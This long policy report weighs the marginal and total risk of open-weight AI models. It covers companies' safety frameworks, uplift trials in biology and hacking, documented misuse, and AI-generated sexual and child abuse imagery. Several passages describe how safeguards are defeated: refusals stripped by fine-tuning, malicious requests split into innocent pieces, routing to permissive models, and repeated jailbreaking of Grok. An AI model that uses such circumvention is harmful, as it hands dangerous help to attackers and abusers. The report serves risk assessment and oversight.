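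Older industries often limit total risk rather than marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which set out what a model must be able to do before stricter measures apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

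European transport regulation uses a moving baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues cite it as a parallel. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But this rule allows no increase in risk, so small increases can't build up, and none of the ten releases would pass it. Railways also differ in that a new one often replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those people have already downloaded.

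### When a rival's model is the baseline

The drift matters more because several developers refer to their rivals in their safety frameworks, the voluntary policies in which AI companies promise certain safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. These safeguards include protection against weight theft and guardrails on use. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 13 organisations had published such a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors.

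OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement of the policy, OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

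Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The current version, in force since July 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to the stricter list alone, but promises to follow it when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes risk reports that assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Those reports could reveal a gradual rise in overall risk that a purely marginal measure would hide.

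The other four policies are less direct, at least in the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed. Google DeepMind says it may adjust the security around a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. Under Meta's policy, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, two equally dangerous models from different companies could each stay below that threshold because the other exists. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond existing tools such as internet search, but those tools may or may not include other companies' models.

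Companies defend this practice by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable model has none. They also have a commercial reason for it, since safeguards cost money and slow down releases. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge each other's models well enough to rely on this argument. A company may overestimate what a rival's model can do, or overlook protections that the rival keeps confidential.

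That doubt is weaker when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and test it. Even then, relaxing safeguards would leave the risk unchanged only if criminals knew about the less protected model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. An open model may be harder to set up than the chatbot someone already uses. The argument fails almost entirely for harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or encouragement to commit suicide, because those harms grow with the number of people who use any model with weak guardrails.

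These clauses also create a risk from open releases that the usual calculation leaves out. If a company may relax the safeguards on its closed model because a similar open-weight model is available, publishing the open-weight model adds some risk through the closed one. The open model's developer would not detect this risk by testing its own model.

Subtracting the baseline risk also makes a company look less dangerous when its rivals are reckless. In the discussion beneath *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reasons that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no more than ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives the counterexample of three developers whose risks are independent and 80% each. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 99.2%, compared with 96% if there were only two. The third therefore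 adds 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though it is as dangerous as the others. A developer can make its own share look smaller still by counting its rivals' future models in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Original weights and unguarded copies

Most major open-weight models are released at least twice. The original developer publishes the weights with refusals in place, and within days a modifier publishes a version without guardrails. People often argue about the marginal risk of "uncensored" models without saying which release they mean.

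The marginal risk of publishing a model's original weights is the difference in risk between a world where the developer publishes them and one where it does not. The world with the release has to include everything people will predictably do with the weights, including removing the refusals. The marginal risk of an unguarded version is measured against a world where the original weights, the tools for altering them and every earlier unguarded model are already public. Because this second baseline is much higher, the marginal risk of the unguarded version can be small even when the two releases together have added a great deal of risk.

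The 0.2 percentage points in the invented example can be divided in different ways between publishing the original model and sharing an unguarded copy. If almost anyone who wants to misuse the model can remove its refusals at home, publishing the original might raise the yearly chance of the attack from 2.0% to 2.18%, and sharing an unguarded copy would then raise it only to 2.2%. If removing the refusals took rare skill, publishing the original might raise the chance only to 2.04%, and the shared copy would add the other 0.16 points. The total is the same in both cases, but most of it follows from the developer's decision alone in the first case and depends on a modifier sharing a copy in the second.

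The evidence on cost supports assessing marginal risk at the original release. Removing refusals is now so quick and cheap that a determined attacker doesn't need to wait for someone else to do it. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that its model was safe when released and that modifiers created the danger. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss fit this reasoning.

Publishing the original would add some risk even if nobody removed its refusals, because people can jailbreak it without an account that the developer could close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their providers control and monitor access.

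A ready-made unguarded model can, however, add risk by sparing users the work of removing the guardrails. According to the same report, many users won't have the skill or incentive to do this themselves, and taking models down from hosting sites is a significant barrier for many casual misusers. Kapoor and colleagues found this with image models, where non-experts could use a specially adapted model much more easily once someone had shared it.

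Automated tools have weakened this point since 2025 but have not eliminated it. A person still has to know the tools exist, choose a suitable model, and have a machine that can alter and run it. Few people own a machine that can do this with the leading models. For everyone else, an unguarded model becomes usable when a host offers it as a service, as one company did with GLM-5.3. Hosting the model could add more risk than publishing the unguarded file.

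How much of the marginal risk comes from the original weights, and how much from unguarded copies, also depends on the kind of harm. Someone planning a biological attack has a strong motive and probably some technical ability, and would not give up because removing a model's guardrails took an hour, so nearly all the marginal risk comes from the original weights. Fraud, harassment and sexual images can involve large numbers of people with little skill and a passing motive, who are more likely to use whatever is easiest to find. Unguarded copies therefore account for more of the marginal risk of these harms.

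The marginal risk of one modifier is smaller than the marginal risk of the whole practice. For most individual modifiers, refusing to share would probably change nothing, because somebody else would publish a similar copy within days. But 10a Labs counted more than 1,000 accounts that remove refusals, and the same reasoning applies to each of them. If they all stopped, the people who rely on ready-made copies would lose them.

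The argument from replacement is strongest for a modifier who has only removed refusals, because anyone with the tools can produce nearly the same file. But Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Few people may be able to reproduce such a variant, so it needs its own comparison with the baseline.

This is one reason a single assessment at release can't be final. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. If a model like it can still be jailbroken, its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken its guardrails further. They want developers to decide in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation.

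## Evidence on biological weapons and cyberattacks

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and set everyone the same task. Researchers have done this mainly in biology, where people fear a model could guide someone with little training through work that used to need an expert. For cyberattacks, they have mostly tested models without human participants, because a model connected to the right software can carry out much of an attack itself.

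### Novices in the laboratory

The American research institute RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early comparisons in 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that both looked at written work, such as planning procedures and finding information. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that earlier controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models helped people much beyond what the internet already offered. Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than the open-weight ones people can download today and the studies involved no laboratory work.

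Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, ran a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants got a list of goals and an inventory that included useless materials, and had to work out the rest. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

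Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, slightly more than the 5% researchers usually accept.

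The trial could have missed a real effect because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. The lower numbers left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. An increase of 1.4 times would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely for models of that generation, but a modest one is quite possible.

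The chat records show some of the reasons the models gave only limited help. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a photograph of their work.

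The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that a company places around a model. Hong and colleagues do not describe removing the refusals trained into the models, so the participants had partly guarded models. Refusals probably mattered little, since growing cells and assembling harmless DNA are ordinary laboratory tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, which the researchers registered publicly before they began.

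### Novices at a computer

Models helped far more when people could do the whole task on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with the internet but no AI had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

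The groups were small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, sometimes with a model and sometimes without. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, worked on the longer design problems, usually one each. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions posted online. But the gap between results with and without a model is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

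Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. The questions were ones a biology student might ask, and for these the closed models of mid-2025 already gave most of what an unguarded model would have. Refusals matter more when a request is openly harmful.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities, and that uplift could grow as users gain practice or as software lets models do more of the work unaided. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks.

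Making a biological weapon requires both computer-based work and laboratory work, so a model that helps greatly with the first may change little if the second remains the obstacle. Laboratory work is less of an obstacle for people who already have some training. The review suggests that people with basic university-level biology may benefit more from a model than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial of complete beginners may therefore understate how much a model helps a biology graduate.

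Both trials also used closed models that are now old. Based on the delay Raschka measured, today's best open-weight models are more than a year ahead of those models on general tests. The trial results therefore don't show how much a current open-weight model would help in the laboratory, with or without its refusals.

### A trial with two open-weight models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial that used open-weight models. The American start-up ran the trial before publishing Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Twenty people with no science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

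Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without a model. The task was also so hard that participants would have scored zero whether the model helped a little or not at all. The scores suggest that five hours with a leading open-weight model is rarely enough for a beginner to write a sound plan. But the single high score deserves more attention than the average, because the concern is about rare attackers, who may be unusual users.

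Refusals may also have lowered Beam's score in the trial, perhaps as much as gaps in its knowledge did. Reflection AI does not mention removing them for the trial, though someone modifying the model can do so. In a separate test, the company gave 13 open-weight models 398 high-risk requests, which SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had written as ones that a model for the general public should decline. Beam refused about 65% of them, second only to Muse Glimmer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused about 61%, and the other ten models, including Kimi K3, refused 36% or fewer.

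In the test, ten of these 13 models, as originally released, answered roughly two-thirds or more of the requests. Removing the refusals from such a model changes less than it would for Beam or gpt-oss, so more of the marginal risk comes from the original release.

All 13 models tested, including Beam, scored between 48% and 61% on SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. The median expert scored below 31% on questions in their own field. Most beginners who used models that outscore experts on such a test still could not write a plan, which matches what Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

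### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The trials left at least some refusals in place. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b without them, using a version that Wallace and colleagues had modified as an attacker might. No human participants used it, so the tests measured what the model could answer, not how much it would help anyone.

They compared this version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that they ran without refusals on the biology tests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last row of the table covers four outside tests by SecureBio, which did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3.

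| Biology test | What it covers | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that people rarely write down | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
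| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than its rivals |
| SecureBio tests (average) | Virology, molecular biology and work with pathogens | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

One of these tests shows that refusals can hide a model's abilities. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused them all, while the modified version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. The modified version still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

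OpenAI compared modified gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Modified gpt-oss did no better overall, so the company's safety advisory group concluded that it was also below "High", according to the model card.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss may add a "small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but does not significantly advance the frontier. Later accounts tend to report only half of this conclusion. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says the release could add new biorisk capabilities, omitting both the word "small" and the point about the frontier. The model card emphasizes that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That comparison covers the released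 model, but the modified version was generally the most capable open-weight model tested.

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, because it did not modify them or give them the same tools. It therefore underestimated the worst that people could do with them. OpenAI expects that these differences favoured its own model. If so, gpt-oss added even less risk than the scores suggest, but the models that people could already download were more dangerous than the tests showed.

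OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model, and its team may not have found the limit of the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues say that their specialist training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also advise developers to look at absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The paper is somewhat more credible because it reports a result that counts slightly against the release.

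### Tests of hacking skill

Removing refusals did not change gpt-oss's results on OpenAI's hacking tests, because the released model never refused them. Wallace and colleagues used small simulated networks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program and recover a hidden piece of text. Further training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

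Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning working approaches too early. These are general weaknesses of AI agents, not specific to hacking, and developers have worked hard to reduce them because paying customers want reliable agents. The 2025 result therefore soon became outdated. By July 2026, OpenAI's own models, running with reduced refusals, could break into Hugging Face.

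More recent figures for open-weight models come from Reflection AI, which tested Beam and competing models on 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular, a security-testing company. The two strongest models solved 31 of them. Most models solved nearly all of the easy challenges but only one to six of the 14 hard ones, and only one model solved the single expert-level challenge. Beam did better than the other Western open-weight models but trailed the top models.

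Scores on puzzles like these can overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. The puzzles have a known solution and nobody defending the system, which makes them easier than a real attack. But Reflection AI used general-purpose software to run the models and says that a better set-up could raise the scores materially. The company concludes that Beam's hacking ability is similar to that of comparable open-weight models. This comparison doesn't establish how much any of them would help a criminal.

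### Demonstrations for journalists and lawmakers

Demonstrations in 2026 reached far more people than these tests. In May, the Financial Times and the security company Alice tested altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 with forbidden questions. According to The Irish Times, the models answered questions about poisons and a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing card details. Google replied that altered weights are a known challenge for every open model and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch.

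In April, researchers from NCITE, the counterterrorism consortium, gave members of the House of Representatives a closed-door demonstration. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), their findings show that extremists are increasingly turning to models without guardrails. NCITE held another demonstration on Capitol Hill in September (NCITE, 2026). At one session for lawmakers, students and members of Congress typed in scenarios about attacks and explosives, and the models gave detailed answers, according to UNO Alumni, a publication of the university where NCITE is based.

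A language model's detailed answer may be wrong and still read as fluently as a correct one, and few journalists or politicians could spot a mistake in a chemical procedure. The newspaper reported that the models responded, but not that a specialist checked the responses. Hong and colleagues found errors in what much stronger models told people about harmless laboratory work.

Some of the answers would also have been available without a model. The Financial Times, for example, asked for the lethal dose of a well-known poison, the kind of figure that toxicology references print. The original model's refusal made this information look more secret than it was. The demonstrations did not compare the models' answers with what people could find without them, so they do not show whether an unguarded model adds anything.

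Even a correct answer that attackers didn't already know is only part of what they need. They still have to obtain the materials, carry out the work safely and notice when it goes wrong. Code is a partial exception, because a person can run it immediately and ask the model to fix whatever fails, but code that works on the author's machine may still be useless against a defended target.

The demonstrations confirm that people can now easily obtain a model that doesn't refuse. After the April session, the Republican congressman Andy Ogles went further and said that the software could be used to "build weapons of mass destruction", WXXI News reports. A chat session can't show that, and the trials with real people give little support for it so far.

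### Recorded misuse

Records of real use would be better evidence than any test, but few exist for unguarded models. The Counter Extremism Project found a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about researching explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The person who made it named a landmark in the United States as the target, but the claim doesn't show that the model's answer was right or that the person meant to act.

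Alice found similar evidence on a cybercrime forum, where one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls and another recommended a tool for removing them. This shows that criminals know about unguarded models, and 10a Labs' malicious GitHub projects show that some people build on them. We can't tell from these findings how many victims there were, or whether the criminals would have done as well with other tools.

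Companies that run closed models can see much more. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described the most notable cases the company had disrupted since December 2025, from espionage to fraud.

Several of the attacks were serious. A group of Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rewrite its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang broke into a software supplier and used it to reach about 200 of its customers. The criminals collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state teams and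 individuals.

These attackers used a guarded closed model. Their use of it is strong evidence that AI helps with real cyberattacks, but not that open-weight models have done so. If anything, it suggests that capable attackers preferred a stronger model with refusals to a weaker one without them. Claude's refusals were also easy to get around for cyberattacks. Claude refused nine of one Iranian user's ten plainly malicious requests, but the user had more success after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

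The biology cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic described five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that they intended harm. In one, its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu. The filters restricted that researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help mostly clerical.

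Anthropic says laboratory evaluations of models provide evidence of capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon. It presents its cases of scientists using Claude as the real-world evidence that evaluations lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* applies the quoted words to the cases instead. The cases document research that could serve medicine or a weapon, but not an attack or an attempt at one.

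Anthropic could detect these users, ban them and warn the authorities, none of which the developer of an open-weight model could have done. But the bans were hard to enforce. Anthropic linked the grant application to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's operator returned within days of being banned. The platform's developers had also built a mechanism that used a more permissive model from another company for requests Claude would refuse. A refusal by one model therefore offers less protection when another will answer, whether that other model is open-weight or closed and poorly guarded.

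A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the engineering but did not affect the finished system, because it runs on local models on the service's own premises. Anthropic could document the case only because the consultant had used a closed model for the programming.

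Anthropic sells closed models, and an account of misuse it caught is good publicity for monitoring. It also chose which cases to publish. But Anthropic admits in the report that users evaded its bans and that Claude sometimes complied when it should have refused. Those admissions are easier to believe because they don't flatter the company.

### Where the evidence points

In biology, the evidence suggests that AI models help people a lot with written and computer-based tasks, while the benefit in the laboratory is modest and uncertain. Both findings come from closed models of mid-2025. Nobody in these trials used an unguarded model, so the extra effect of removing refusals has to be inferred from other tests. It is probably small for ordinary research questions, which the models answered anyway, and larger for openly harmful ones, where gpt-oss's score rose from zero to above the experts'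 once refusals were removed. The greater concern is someone with some training using a newer model, the combination these studies tested least.

There is firm evidence that AI helps real hackers, though the best-documented cases involve closed models. Refusals seem to matter less here, because an attacker's request often looks like a security tester's. The main advantage of an open-weight model for an attacker is that nobody can close the account or read the logs. The leading open-weight models can handle routine attacks but fail at most hard ones, and they have trailed closed models by six or seven months.

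The evidence on terrorism with conventional weapons consists only of scattered claims and demonstrations. People have long learned from other sources how to make explosives, so the marginal risk may be small. Hunter's worry that an agreeable model might encourage a lonely person to act is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

A shortage of reports about unguarded models is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because misuse of downloaded weights is harder to detect than misuse of a closed service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance some group is misusing models in a particular way. If a closed service would catch and disclose such misuse 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that chance to about 17%. If the group is using downloaded weights and there is only a 10% chance that anyone would find out, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 47%.

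How much the absence of known cases tells us also depends on the harm. A biological attack with many victims would be noticed even if investigators never learned which model had helped, so the absence of one would be some evidence about completed attacks but little about preparations. Cyberattacks are visible to their victims, but the traces left in a network rarely identify the attacker's model. In July, Hugging Face recorded thousands of an intruder's actions but didn't know whose models had carried them out until OpenAI recognised the models as its own.

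## Evidence on sexual images and child abuse material

The added risk of open weights is best documented for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Most of the models involved generate images or video. Their users don't need a laboratory or access to a defended network to cause harm, because making or sharing the output is itself harmful.

### Why the marginal risk is larger here than in hacking

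Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that the marginal risk was considerable for sexual images but low for automated searches for software flaws.

People faked sexual images for years before open image models existed, using Photoshop, which took skill, and later face-swapping programs. One bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models add to the risk because people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and many run on a phone or laptop. The developer of a closed image model can at least block requests for sexual images.

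Attackers looking for software flaws, by contrast, already had good automated tools, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for this. Keeping a model closed would also have helped less, because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. Defenders can use a model to search for flaws before attackers do, but an image model gives no such advantage to a person whose face it puts in a fake sexual image.

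The judgement about images has held up better than the one about hacking because it rested on the assumption that people would keep misusing released models whatever later developers did. But it was based on reported incidents and didn't include an estimate of how many such images people would have made without open models. Later studies have counted models and images, but none directly measures how many more images people have made because of open models.

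### Shared models that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and they had been downloaded almost 15 million times. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the uploaders had shared only one. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

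The researchers then manually checked 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. More than 2,000 were built to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face 197. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind at the time, and Google has its own closed image models, but the counts come from public data that others could check.

The study measured downloads rather than the images people made, and the researchers chose not to generate any themselves, so it doesn't show how people used the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Those shares probably understate how many of the models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The count also leaves out models that people kept private.

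For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from one section of the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos that people had made with AI. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Open models dominated. The Stable Diffusion family produced over 40% of the images, and another open family produced about two-thirds of the videos.

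These figures depend on software that estimates which model made a picture, and on an AI classifier that separated celebrities from other people with 88% accuracy. Forum users who trade tips about open models will also use them more than the general public does. Even so, the models shared on the forum mostly depict female celebrities, while most of the images depict ordinary people, a difference that a count of models alone would not reveal. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so much of the harm would continue even if every model of a named person were removed.

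*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a larger and more recent count, found 23,947 image models tailored for harmful uses on eight sites up to May 2026. Its definition of harmful covers anything that at least one of the sites prohibited or restricted, so the total includes pornography of fictional adults and models that copy protected characters. It also counts versions and copies separately. Only 935 entries advertised the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors.

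### What the child abuse figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation with legal permission to assess child sexual abuse material, publishes the main figures. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, IWF, 2026). Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) gives a figure for the first half of 2026, but only for still images.

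| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,030 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,590 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included |

The approximate numbers are based on the IWF's totals and assume that it counted both years in the same way. They suggest that still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose from almost nothing, and that still images then passed the 2025 total within six months. Such large swings probably reflect both how much offenders made and which collections analysts happened to find. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets depicting the same child, so the figures don't count individual victims.

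The true amount is almost certainly higher. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that its analysts can't see material on private devices or encrypted networks, and that they sometimes recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the child in it. AI material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. The IWF campaigns for compulsory safety testing of models, which gives it a reason to stress the growth in AI material.

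None of these totals shows how many of the images came from open models. The evidence that offenders favor open models comes from analysts' reading of offenders' forums, where these models "remain the tool of choice". Casper and colleagues also call modified open image models the most common tools for making such material, but they cite earlier IWF work and a study by Hawkins and colleagues that did not cover child abuse material. The claim therefore depends mostly on the IWF, though it is plausible because offenders have a reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors.

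### Removing a safeguard and adding an ability

Many of the image models in these counts can do something the original model could not, whereas abliterating a language model adds no new abilities. Whoever modifies the image model trains a small add-on file on pictures of one person, and users load it alongside an open model to generate that person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found that this training takes a few dozen photographs and a good home computer.

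Developers have little defence against the use of their models to make abuse images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would stop a model from producing such images, using a harmless subject as a stand-in. Filtering gave closed models limited protection. It gave open-weight models none, because fine-tuning can teach a model the missing concept even if the filter removed every picture of a child. Filtering also made the models worse at generating harmless pictures of children. Its protection lasted longer in the biology tests by O'Brien and colleagues, probably because a model needs far fewer examples to learn what something looks like than to learn a technical subject.

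The defences that modifiers usually offer are weaker when they add an ability to a model than when they remove its refusals. Someone who removes refusals from a language model can point to its many uses and to other modifiers who would have published a similar copy. But someone who trains a sexual model on one woman's photographs has already chosen the victim and the purpose, and if the woman is not famous, probably nobody else would have made that model. The user who generates the picture is still to blame, but the modifier has made most of the decisions that lead to the harm.

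A modifier who makes a likeness model for an innocent use such as parody is less to blame. But the modifier could have asked for permission, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people depicted had given it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two modifiers contribute to an image. Many of the celebrity add-ons that Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* examined in July 2025 were designed to work with general-purpose pornographic image generators. The add-on's maker can say that it only captures a face, but that defense fails when the file's name or description advertises sexual use, as it did in many of these cases. The generator's maker can say that it depicts nobody in particular, which is a stronger defense because sexual images of fictional adults have lawful uses.

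Someone who adapts a model to make child abuse material can do wrong before anyone uses it. The IWF has found models that offenders trained on images of known survivors, at least one of whom is now an adult, and it describes this as victimising them again. In December 2025 it found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some of identified victims. The claim that a tool is neutral until someone uses it doesn't excuse the people who made these models. Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to make child abuse material or to distribute such a model.

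### Closed image generators with weak guardrails

Closed services have also produced such images on a large scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. This figure is not directly comparable with their 4chan count, because "sexualised" is a wider category than the explicit images they counted there, and one section of a forum covers only a small part of what people make with open models. But a closed model with weak guardrails in a popular product can quickly affect a very large number of victims, and its users don't have to install anything.

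The owner of a closed service can at least change it for everyone at once, but Grok shows that owners sometimes fail to, or don't try hard enough. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. It also cites one from January 2026 about a Telegram channel where people were still jailbreaking Grok "over and over again".

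Monitoring does seem to deter the most cautious offenders. The IWF has seen people on dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, because the company could trace them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services. This is unusually direct evidence that losing the developer's oversight adds risk, because offenders themselves say they choose downloaded models to avoid it. The Grok estimate suggests that many other people are less careful.

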